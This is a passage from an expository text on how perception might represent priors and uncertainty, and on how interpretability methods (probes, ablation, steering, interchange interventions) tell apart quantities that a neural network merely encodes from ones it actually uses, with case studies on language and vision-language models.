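This counts strongly against a fixed table. But the drift requires only a running average of recent distances, a single number rather than a set of probabilities. In a study by Körding and Wolpert (2004), people reached for a target without seeing their finger, except for a glimpse halfway. The display showed the finger shifted sideways by a random amount, drawn from a distribution with one peak for some people and two for others. Their corrections came to suit the distribution they had experienced, so they had learned more than its average. They might still have learned only which correction goes with which glimpse.

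### Carrying a prior to another task

Maloney and Mamassian proposed a test, which Colombo and Seriès recommend, of whether people store priors, stimulus noise and the penalties for errors separately. People first learn two tasks that differ in all three. They then face a new task that combines, say, the prior from the first with the noise from the second. Someone who has stored these elements separately should do well almost at once, whereas someone who has learned a lookup table for each task would have to learn a new one. Evans looked for the same kind of evidence in speakers who learn a new name.

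Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) ran an early test of transfer, using the assumption that light comes from above. People looked at and touched shaded shapes that could be seen as either bulges or hollows. The shapes they felt matched the shading only if the light came from an unusual direction. Their judgements of shape shifted to suit that direction, and so did their judgements of lightness in a different task that they had not practised.

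The transfer between shape and lightness judgements counts against the idea that each prior belongs to a single task. A separate table for each task would not produce it, so the two judgements probably share a cause. But the transfer does not refute Orlandi, who claims only that priors stay within perception and allows that suitable experience can retrain a bias. A single adjustable connection serving both judgements would explain the result. A shift in the assumed direction of light also does not show that the system represents how probable each direction is. To test that, an experimenter could vary the range of light directions during training while keeping the average the same. If the system represents these probabilities, the prior should influence both tasks less after training with a wide range.

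Colombo and Seriès warn that priors may often be specific to one task and so not transfer to another. A failure to transfer would therefore be evidence against a prior shared by two tasks, but not against a separate prior for each.

Good performance can also be misleading evidence that a system represents uncertainty. Orhan and Ma (2017) trained an artificial network to estimate a quantity from two cues, froze it, and built it into a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three almost perfectly, which suggested that the frozen part passed on the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a "copycat" that passed on the first two cues unchanged would do equally well, because the larger network could compute the uncertainty from them.

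The researchers therefore added the requirement that a network that represents the probabilities should keep the information it needs for them and discard the rest. They trained networks on the responses of two groups of 50 simulated neurons, whose overall strength of response varied between trials, and then trained probes to recover both the correct probabilities and the original input. The probes recovered the probabilities fairly well, but they also recovered the input about as well as they did from the copycat. When the researchers trained networks only on weak signals and tested them on stronger ones, some estimated the quantity well but treated every trial as equally uncertain.

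This is a convincing objection to inferring a representation of uncertainty from that kind of transfer. It does not affect the result about light, since passing on the image unchanged would not explain why practice with shapes alters lightness. The added requirement is also very strict, because a system might keep the original input for other purposes and still use a separate state for variance. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker test, which requires only that a simple weighted sum can recover the probabilities. The copycat passes that test for combining cues, as expected from the example of pooled spikes. The trained networks did not consistently pass it on harder tasks.

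### Uncertainty in neural activity

The most direct evidence that the brain represents uncertainty would be a brain state that varies with uncertainty from trial to trial and affects choices accordingly. Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020) looked for one in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*. Monkeys saw a tilted pattern and decided which of two categories it came from. Both categories had the same average tilt, but the tilts varied more in one than in the other.

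The right choice in such a task depends on how uncertain the animal's reading is. Suppose the two categories are equally common and their tilts have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees. If the animal's reading has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it should choose the wide category for any reading more than 6.3 degrees from the average. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees, it should do so only beyond 13.4 degrees. With a reading 10 degrees from the average, the animal should therefore choose the wide category in the first case and the narrow one in the second.

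The researchers used the activity of neurons in the monkeys' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, to estimate how well each possible tilt of the stimulus fitted the animal's information on each trial. The resulting curve, which includes the uncertainty about the tilt, predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate did. This was true even after the researchers accounted for differences in the stimulus, so random fluctuations in the neurons' activity seemed to matter.

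The result connects neural activity to choices in the way a Bayesian model predicts, but the decoder, rather than the brain, may have done part of the computation. Kalburge and Lengyel call this the "readout fallacy". An early visual area preserves much of the image, so a good enough decoder can calculate the uncertainty from its activity whether or not the brain does. The link with choices doesn't fully answer this objection, because if later areas use the activity in any way, its fluctuations will affect what the animal does.

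A correlation between neural activity and choice may also arise because the decision affects the neurons. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged their own movement. Closer analysis showed that responses in one area mainly reflected sensory input, while signals related to the animal's choice dominated those in the other, although neurons in both areas had seemed to respond to the stimulus in similar ways.

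Silencing neurons can help to separate these possibilities. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes experiments in which four macaques judged motion or form. The researchers compared the correlation between neural signals and choices before and after inactivating part of the visual cortex. The same comparison for decoded uncertainty would show whether its correlation with choices depends on the silenced neurons. But silencing neurons could disturb the estimate of tilt as well as its uncertainty, so it could not by itself show that the brain uses a state as a variance.

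A more selective experiment would have to change only the uncertainty, and neuroscientists disagree about which feature of neural activity carries it. In the scheme with votes, fewer spikes mean more uncertainty. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes that activity at each moment is a sample from the probable scenes, so greater variability means more uncertainty. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) proposes that uncertainty is carried by the variation between neurons in how strongly they amplify their input.

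An experimenter could test each proposal on the task with two categories. They would try to keep the neurons' estimate at 10 degrees while changing the proposed feature from its value for a standard deviation of 2 degrees to its value for a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the brain uses that feature as a measure of uncertainty, the monkey should switch from the wide category to the narrow one.

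## How interpretability separates decodable quantities from used ones

The selective changes that are hard to make in a monkey's brain are much easier to make in an artificial neural network, because researchers can record and overwrite any internal value while the network runs. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, relies on this access. Researchers can usually decode many quantities from a network's internal values, but the network may use only some of them.

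### Training a probe

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives, using weights fixed during training. The numbers that a particular input produces are the network's *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token (a word or part of a word) has its own list, and each layer adds its results to that list instead of replacing it (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026). Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. A quantity that an early layer writes there can stay readable many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

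To train a linear probe for distance, a researcher gives the network photographs of objects at known distances and records the activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ in one layer. The probe's estimate is a weighted sum,

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

and the researcher chooses the weights and the constant b that make the squared errors as small as possible. The network itself doesn't change. The researcher then tries the probe on new photographs. Its usual score, R², is the share of the variation in distance that it accounts for. If the distances have a variance of 100 and the probe's squared errors average 4, R² is 0.96.

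### What a successful probe leaves open

A high score shows that distance is *decodable* from that layer, but the network may have done nothing to make it so. If the input includes a reading from a laser rangefinder, for example, a probe will find the distance in every layer that passes the reading along. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore counts a quantity as learned only if no function as simple as the probe can recover it from the input.

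Suppose instead that the input gives only how far below the horizon an object's base appears. For a camera 1.6 m above flat ground, this is 0.16 at 10 m, 0.08 at 20 m and 0.04 at 40 m. The distance doubles each time the input halves, so it isn't a linear function of the input. If a linear probe recovers the distance accurately from a later layer, the network must have transformed the input nonlinearly by that point.

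The condition rules out more than one might expect because, as Li and colleagues point out, even simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. A probe that finds such facts in a language model may therefore reveal more about text than about the model.

A probe can also succeed because of its own flexibility. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations that 26 different numbers produced in language models. The probes had 4,096 weights to match 26 values, so they fit perfectly in every layer, and the fit could not show which layers mattered.

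Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. For comparison, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

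| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the second can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same random tag in the control, so the best model for the control only memorises each word's tag. Researchers now often design the control around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when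 the researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

A researcher could test whether a distance probe reads only the visual angle by shuffling the distance labels among photographs with the same angle.

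*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe shows only that a linear probe can't recover the quantity at that point in the network. The quantity may still be present in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Even if a selective probe decodes a quantity that the network has clearly computed, that quantity may be a by-product. To find out whether the network uses the quantity, researchers have to interfere with it.

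### Ablation and steering

In *ablation*, a researcher removes a quantity and measures what the network can no longer do. Suppose that a layer has two activations and that a probe computes distance, in metres, as 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. For an object 10 m away, the activations might be (5, 10), since 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. Subtracting 10 times the probe's direction, (0.8, 0.6), leaves (−3, 4), for which the probe's output is 0. If the researcher subtracts the probe's output times this direction for every photograph, the new output is always 0, and the part of the activations perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. A network that uses this direction to judge size should now judge it badly.

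Almost any damage can make a network perform worse, so researchers also remove random directions for comparison. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to take apart a probe that predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own answers reversed up to 27% of those answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%.

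Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a clearer example in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers on strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A natural explanation of this skill posits depth, the number of brackets currently open. Probes could partly recover depth even in the harder versions of the task, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true values. Yet when they removed the probe's directions in those versions, accuracy did not drop.

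The networks relied on attention, the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each closing bracket, almost all the attention in the second layer went to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random connection.

This is good evidence that the networks can do the task without the decoded depth, but weaker evidence that they normally ignore it, because further interventions suggested that the decoded directions help steer attention to the right bracket. A network may also store the same information in two places, in which case removing one copy would change little.

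*Steering* shifts a quantity instead of removing it. In the example with two activations, adding 5 times the probe's direction changes (5, 10) to (9, 13), which raises the probe's output from 10 m to 15 m. If the network uses this direction as distance and the object spans 0.1 radian, the judged size should rise from 1 m to 1.5 m.

Cacioli's study shows why steering is a useful check on a probe. The 26 numbers formed an orderly pattern in the activations, spaced roughly by their logarithms, and the pattern was clearest in the later layers. The models also had to judge which of two quantities was larger. In early layers, pushing the activations along the direction for magnitude changed these judgements 4.1 times as much as pushing them in random directions. In the later layers, it changed them only 1.2 times as much, so a researcher who relied on the pattern alone would have looked for the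 comparison in the wrong layers.

### Interchange intervention

Steering along a probe's direction can produce activations that no real input would. An *interchange intervention* instead uses a value the network itself produced. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input and records the candidate state, then runs it on a *base* input and substitutes the recorded state.

Suppose the base photograph shows an object that spans 0.1 radian at 10 m, and the network correctly estimates its height as 1 m. In the source, an object spans 0.05 radian at 40 m, and the network correctly estimates 2 m. The researcher copies the candidate state from source to base, and the network's new answer indicates what the state contributes.

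| New answer | Calculation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.1 × 40 | The network uses the state as distance |
| 2 m | 0.05 × 40 | The state already carries size |
| 0.5 m | 0.05 × 10 | The network uses the state as visual angle |
| 1 m | 0.1 × 10 | The experiment found no effect |

The 4 m answer is the most informative because neither object is 4 m tall, so the network can reach it only by combining the angle from one photograph with something from the other. The choice of source also matters. If the source object spanned 0.1 radian at 20 m, it would be 2 m tall, and a distance state and a size state would both give an answer of 2 m.

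As with the leaning card, the researcher should also repeat the test with a base and a source that indicate distance by different cues, to rule out a state that registers only one cue.

The researcher must also copy only part of the layer. If they replaced the entire layer, everything after it would depend on the source alone, and the answer would always be 2 m. They can copy certain neurons or, in the version that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls a distributed interchange intervention, certain directions. Say the base activations are (5, 10) again and the source activations are (35, 20), which the probe decodes as 40 m. Removing the base's distance leaves (−3, 4), and adding 40 times the probe's direction gives (29, 28). The probe now decodes 40 m, and the rest of the activations still comes from the base.

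Researchers use these tests to compare a whole network with a simple algorithm. Here, the algorithm computes D from the cues and multiplies it by A. Researchers match the variable D to a part of the network and perform the same interchange on both. Setting D to 40 in the algorithm gives 4 m, so the network should also give 4 m after its interchange. If the outputs match for every intervention of this kind, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that its variables correspond to parts of the network and affect one another as those parts do.

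*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats a single disagreement as a counterexample to the exact relation. Trained networks rarely agree in every case, so researchers usually report the proportion of cases that do, which *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, calls interchange intervention accuracy. A network that gave the predicted answer for 184 of 200 pairs of photographs would score 0.92. The method needs a limit on how complicated the matching can be, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without one almost any algorithm matches any network.

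Causal abstraction lets us treat the dispute between mediated and direct explanations as a comparison of algorithms. An algorithm that looks up size in a table of angles and cues has no variable for distance, D. If the network implements that algorithm, we have no reason to expect that any part of it will yield 4 m when we copy its activity between inputs with different cues.

### How a language model judges when a line is full

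Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026, first released in October 2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined something close to a perceptual judgement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts the next token has to predict the breaks. A person typing can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines.

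In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the word and the space before it bring the line to 46. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new line.

The obvious explanation posits the number of characters so far, the width of the line, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. The researchers found states for all four. A linear probe recovered the character count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, but they warn that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. Ten features together cover the curve, each responding to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55.

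In the first layer, several attention heads (units that each draw on earlier tokens in their own way) roughly estimate the number of characters since the last line break, using the number of tokens as a cue. They in effect multiply the token count by about four, the average number of characters per token, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer refine the result.

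Other heads compare the count with the width. An attention head measures how well a pattern from the current token matches patterns from earlier tokens, and draws most information from the best matches. This matching can measure a difference. In a simplified version, each count n sits on a circle at an angle of 2n degrees, and each width w at 2w degrees. If a head turns all the counts forward by 16 degrees, a count of 42 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 72 with a width of 80. The match is best whenever 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

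The real heads do something similar on the more complicated curve. Before the turn, the patterns for count and width had a similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. After it, they matched almost perfectly at a small offset. One head alone would not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but the model has several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the relevant values.

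The last comparison is between the characters remaining and the length of the next word. Late in the network, the two vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a random place with a line break above a random place without one 91% of the time.

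The researchers tested whether the model uses the character count in two ways. First, they removed the directions that carry the count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere, as expected if the model used these directions specifically for line breaks. Then they replaced the count in the aluminum example with the average activations for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Replacing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to produce this change. Both kinds of test also worked on the state for characters remaining.

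The second test is close to an interchange intervention, except that the replacement is an average over many texts. The averaging helps to show what the state stands for, because the lines in those texts ranged from 15 to 150 characters wide, so the same count occurred with many different amounts of space remaining. If the state had carried only the space remaining, the activations would have been much less orderly when the researchers sorted them by count.

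The researchers also induced a characteristic error in the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the string "@@", which marks a new starting point. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, these heads also attended to it, and the model no longer predicted a line break. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had a moderate effect that left the line break as the most likely token. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly connected with code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. Marr recommended looking for mistakes like this one, which is hard to explain unless the model uses these heads to find the count.

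The evidence for a mediated explanation is strong because the quantities are absent from the input, the researchers traced how the model computes each one from the one before, and changing two of them changed the output. The study does not show how the model arrives at a single width when earlier lines differ in length.

The researchers began with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they had not distinguished the width of the line from the current count and had trained probes for a mixture of the two. They also didn't expect the width to appear only at line breaks. They found the right quantities after breaking the activations down into features and tracing which features affected which others. If a similar search for distance failed in a vision network, the network might still judge size using some other quantity that nobody had thought to look for.

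### Three decodable methods for one oscillator

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) sets out what a researcher should show before claiming that a network uses an intermediate quantity. It begins with a simple task in which y = wx. The network gets several pairs of x and y that share one hidden value of w, and has to give y for a new x. Suppose the first pair is x₁ = 0.2 and y₁ = 0.1, and the new value is x₂ = 0.6. One method computes w = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and multiplies it by 0.6 to get 0.3. Another divides x₂ by x₁ to get 3 and multiplies y₁ by 3, which also gives 0.3. The second method never computes w, just as dividing an angle by a cue never yields a distance.

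They proposed four criteria. A probe should recover the quantity, and networks that encode it better should perform better. The quantity should also account for nearly all the variation in some part of the activations. Finally, changing it inside the network should change the output as the method predicts. They call the third criterion weak causal evidence because a network would be unlikely to devote a part of itself to a quantity it didn't use. But the third criterion is still correlational, and only the fourth tests whether the network uses the quantity.

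The fourth was also by far the hardest to meet. The researchers trained 25 transformers of different sizes, and the larger ones generally encoded w well. When they tried to make each network answer as though w were 0.5, they succeeded fully with 4 and partly with 5.

They then turned to a weight bouncing on a spring. Given its position and velocity at a series of moments, the network had to predict the next ones. Several standard methods can calculate this. Suppose the spring's natural frequency is 1 radian per second, and the weight starts at position 1 with velocity 0. The simplest method multiplies the current rates of change by the time step. For a step of 1 second, it gives position 1 and velocity −1. A Taylor expansion adds corrections for how the rates themselves change, and gives 0.5 and −0.83 with terms up to the third power of the time step. The matrix exponential, which multiplies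 position and velocity by a fixed grid of four numbers, gives the exact answer, which rounds to 0.54 and −0.84.

Each method has its own intermediate quantity, which depends on the spring's frequency and the time step. The table shows the results for the three methods when nothing slowed the weight down. For the last column, the researchers replaced a network's activations with ones they reconstructed from the method's intermediate quantity alone.

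| Method | Best probe score (R²) | Most variation explained | Networks that still beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep (the simplest method and its relatives) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 44% |
| Taylor expansion | 0.67 | 0.53 | 44% |
| Matrix exponential | 0.84 | 0.78 | 72% |

Kantamneni and colleagues found the Taylor expansion's intermediate quantity in the networks' activations but suspected that it was a by-product. To check, they made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes recovered the other two quantities from these about as well as from the real networks, because the three quantities are so closely related that encoding one makes the others partly decodable. A researcher who had tested only the Taylor expansion might have concluded that the networks use its quantity.

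The researchers also altered the time step in the reconstructed activations to see whether the networks would predict as though the time step had changed. This intervention worked best with the matrix exponential, which is the strongest evidence that the networks use it. But the experiments don't rule out that the networks use a mixture of methods, and the evidence became much weaker when the researchers added friction. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and the largest share of variation it explained fell to 0.16.

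### Predicting orbits without Newton's force

Another test for an intermediate quantity is whether a network can apply it to a new task, as a person might use the same assumption about lighting to judge shape and then lightness. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around their suns. The transformer predicted positions in solar systems that were not in its training data with an R² above 0.9999.

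In Newton's explanation, the planet's path depends on the gravitational force between planet and sun, which is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to output this force, giving it the correct answer for 1% of the points in orbits from our solar system. A few examples should have been enough if the network already had a state for the force, or for the masses and distance, but its predictions were poor.

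They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the five did not include distance. When the researchers gave the masses and positions directly to a comparison model, the same program recovered Newton's law. They conclude that the network behaves as though it had a separate rule of thumb for each sample. This conclusion may be too strong, because a search for formulas can also return five different results when the predictions are bad.

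The experiment is good evidence that the network has no force state ready for use in other tasks, but it does not show how the network predicts orbits. The network might use a force state that the extra training failed to connect to the new output. Or it might not need one, since an orbit is an ellipse and the network could fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue the curve.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found signs of both methods. They trained similar networks on exact coordinates instead of the 7,000 bins per axis that Vafa and colleagues had used, and varied how many past positions each network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999.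 The networks that received 100 positions predicted better, even though they encoded force less well.

Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they showed that the quantities are decodable, not that the network uses them. If a network receives two positions as input, accurate prediction of the third may be enough to make some of these quantities decodable. For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the force at that distance is also 1. At steps of 0.2 time units, its horizontal coordinate might be 1.0000, then 0.9801, then 0.9211. Adding the first and third values, subtracting twice the second and dividing by 0.2² gives −0.98, the horizontal part of the force at the second position. Because this is a weighted sum of the two input positions and the output position, a linear probe could find it in any layer that held all three, however the network had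 made its prediction. The same argument doesn't cover the overall strength of the force, which the probes also recovered, because no weighted sum of positions gives it exactly.

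## Depth in vision models and vision-language models

A network that estimates distance from one photograph faces much the same ambiguity as a person with one eye closed. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) describes experiments on MonoDepth, a network trained on road scenes from a camera fixed to a car. The researchers changed only the photographs, not the inside of the network.

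They considered two ways in which the network could work out the distance D of a car ahead. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels, H the car's real height and h its height in the image. Then

D = fH/h.

This is the size formula rearranged, and it works only if the network knows how tall cars are. The other method uses the point where the car's wheels touch the road. If the camera is Y metres above flat ground and that point is y pixels below the horizon, then

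D = fY/y.

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, the car is 1.5 m tall and the camera is 1.6 m above the road. At 20 m, the car is 75 pixels tall and its wheels are 80 pixels below the horizon, so both formulas give 20 m. At 40 m, both measurements are half as large.

To distinguish the two methods, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into road scenes at up to three times their original distance. When they shrank a car and moved it up the image, as perspective requires, the network's estimates were about right. When they moved the car without shrinking it, the estimates were slightly too far and more variable. But when they shrank the car and left its wheels in place, the estimates did not change. In the example, a car 37.5 pixels tall with its wheels 80 pixels below the horizon is 40 m away by the first formula and 20 m by the second, and MonoDepth's estimates followed the second formula.

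So MonoDepth did not get the distance of these cars from their size. The second formula also uses intermediate quantities, the height and tilt of the camera. The height hardly varied in training, so it could be built into the network's weights, as the distance between the windows is built into a rangefinder. The tilt varied a little, because a car rocks on its suspension. When the researchers cropped the photographs to imitate larger tilts, a 10-pixel shift in the horizon produced a shift of about 7 pixels in the network's depth maps. In the example, a tilt that lowered the horizon by 10 pixels would put the wheels 90 pixels below the middle of the image. A network that ignored the tilt would estimate 17.8 m, and one that made 71% of the correction would estimate 19.3 m. The partial correction suggests that MonoDepth responds to something that indicates tilt, but experiments on its inputs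 and outputs can't show whether the network has a separate state for tilt.

### Depth in a network that names objects

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) tested whether depth could be read from a vision transformer that had learned only to classify images, unlike MonoDepth, whose task was to estimate distance. Linear probes estimated the average depth of each small patch of an indoor photograph. Probes on the best layer were off by 0.88 m on average, compared with about 1.07 m for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The random copy did fairly well because its activations still encoded each patch's position, and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something near.

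Sanghavi then removed the direction that each probe read. The probes' error rose by 49% to 165%, whereas removing a random direction made almost no difference in most layers. This does not show that the network uses depth, because removing what a probe reads will harm the probe whether or not the network uses it.

In another experiment, Sanghavi copied the depth component from one photograph's activations to another's. A change in layer 8 kept 76% of its effect on the depth readable one layer later, while a change in layer 1 kept only 12%. Later layers therefore preserve some of the change, but the experiment again relied on probes to measure it. Neither experiment measured whether the network named objects differently, and Sanghavi acknowledges that the results do not show that the network uses depth to classify objects. They support the claim that the network's activations covary with depth,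 and provide some evidence about how one layer affects the next.

### Mistaking height for distance

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a question and answers in words. Usually, a vision encoder converts patches of the image into tokens, and a language model processes these together with the question's tokens. Researchers can therefore ask the model which of two objects is closer and compare its answer with what a probe decodes from its activations.

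In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models treat height in the image as though it were distance, since farther objects usually appear higher in photographs. In one standard depth benchmark, the farther object was clearly higher in 81% of cases and clearly lower in 11%, so a model could do well using height alone. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model they tested, was right 73% of the time when the farther object was higher and 42% when it was lower. Extra training on spatial questions had mixed effects. With two million examples, one small model's accuracy gap between the two cases shrank from 34 percentage points to 3 on a second benchmark, but another's grew from 22 points to 37 on the first.

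Photographs contain other cues that might explain part of the gap, so Min and colleagues also rendered a corridor with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. In these images, an object near the top could be as close as one near the bottom. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower.

The researchers also examined how the models' activations changed when two objects swapped places. Swapping left and right changed the activations along a distinct direction, but the changes for height and distance often overlapped. Models that kept height and distance better separated tended to make the mistake less often. This correlation across models leaves open whether a model that makes the mistake has lost the correct depth information or has it but doesn't use it.

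### Correct depth and wrong answers

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) addresses this question with eleven models from five families. Each rendered scene shows two simple solids in a room with a chequered floor. The solids are between 2.5 and 7 m from the camera and at least 1 m apart in depth. They need not rest on the floor, so their height in the image can vary freely. The model must choose which solid is closer, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

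When the closer solid was larger and lower in the image, Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 94.4% of scenes. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when the closer solid looked smaller and neither was higher, and to 42.8% when the closer one was higher and the two looked equally large. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7.4% in this last kind of scene, so it nearly always chose the lower solid. Yet the floor, the lighting and a slight fog still indicated the correct order. Height misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. Height is also the better guide in ordinary photographs. In the pool the researchers drew on, the lower of two objects was closer in 76% of pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger was closer in only 58% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

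Zou and Marttinen tested whether the models registered the true depth order of two objects. They averaged the activations of the image tokens that covered each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe to tell from the difference which object was closer. They trained the probe on scenes in which neither size nor height predicted depth. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was at least 97% accurate in every layer of the language model.

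In the height conflicts, the readout from the objects was correct in 99.0% of scenes and the model's answer in 42.8%. The model must therefore have answered wrongly despite a correct readout in at least 56% of scenes.

The readout might have come from something other than the image, such as a tendency for cups to be closer than sofas. The researchers therefore replaced each image with a plain grey one or an unrelated picture, keeping the question and the token positions the same. For height conflicts in real photographs, the readout's accuracy dropped from 82.6% to about 40% with either replacement. The readout was also almost as accurate for combinations of object types that were absent from the probe's training data (84.4%) as for all pairs (84.5%).

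These controls show that the probe depends on the image and does not simply repeat the two misleading cues, but they don't show that it reads distance as such. In the rendered scenes, it might read how faded each solid looks in the fog, which would always give the right order. The researchers fitted a new direction for photographs, so the results also don't show whether one state registers depth both from fog and from other cues, such as the texture of a carpet, as a distance state should.

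*When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports that a linear probe's average error in estimating depth rose twelvefold between the first and last layers of Qwen3-VL's language model. This need not conflict with the earlier findings. Ordering two objects is easier than estimating their depths because it requires only the sign of the difference, so their order may stay readable after their exact depths have become hard to recover. On photographs, Zou and Marttinen's readout also became less accurate towards the last layers.

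### Replacing the image with a blank

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a grey image to test the answers themselves. They asked models where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it had to choose between two opposite directions.

| Choice | Probe accuracy | Answers with the photograph | Answers with a grey image |
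|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model can tell left from right only with the photograph. The probe is most accurate for above and below, yet the model's answers about them are no better with the photograph than without it. Amplifying the "above or below" signal inside the model raised its accuracy from 58.5% to about 79%, but the gain was almost as large with a grey image. The amplified signal therefore did not depend on the photograph, and the gain does not prove that the model had unused knowledge of the scene.

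Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected the model's tendency to answer "above". But a tendency that was the same for every question could not give a probe 94% accuracy, so the activations must differ between questions, perhaps because the wording names objects that are usually arranged in one way, such as a lamp and a table.

On depth questions, however, the model did worse with the photograph than without it, so it used the image but tended to give the opposite of the expected answer. When another benchmark asked which object was closer to the camera, the same model answered correctly and needed the image to do so. Liao and colleagues suspect a conflict between conventions about what counts as "front". If the first benchmark counted the farther object as being in front, a model that judged depth well would score below chance. Rewording the options as "closer" and "farther"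 didn't help, but it wouldn't if the answer key kept the same convention. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models misperceive depth.

### The state that produces the answer

A correct depth order in the object tokens can influence the answer only if it affects the last input token, from which the model predicts its reply. Zou and Marttinen trained two probes on that token's activations. One predicted which object was closer, and the other predicted which letter, A or B, stood for the closer object. In the rendered scenes, the object probe was generally near chance, while the letter probe reached 91.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

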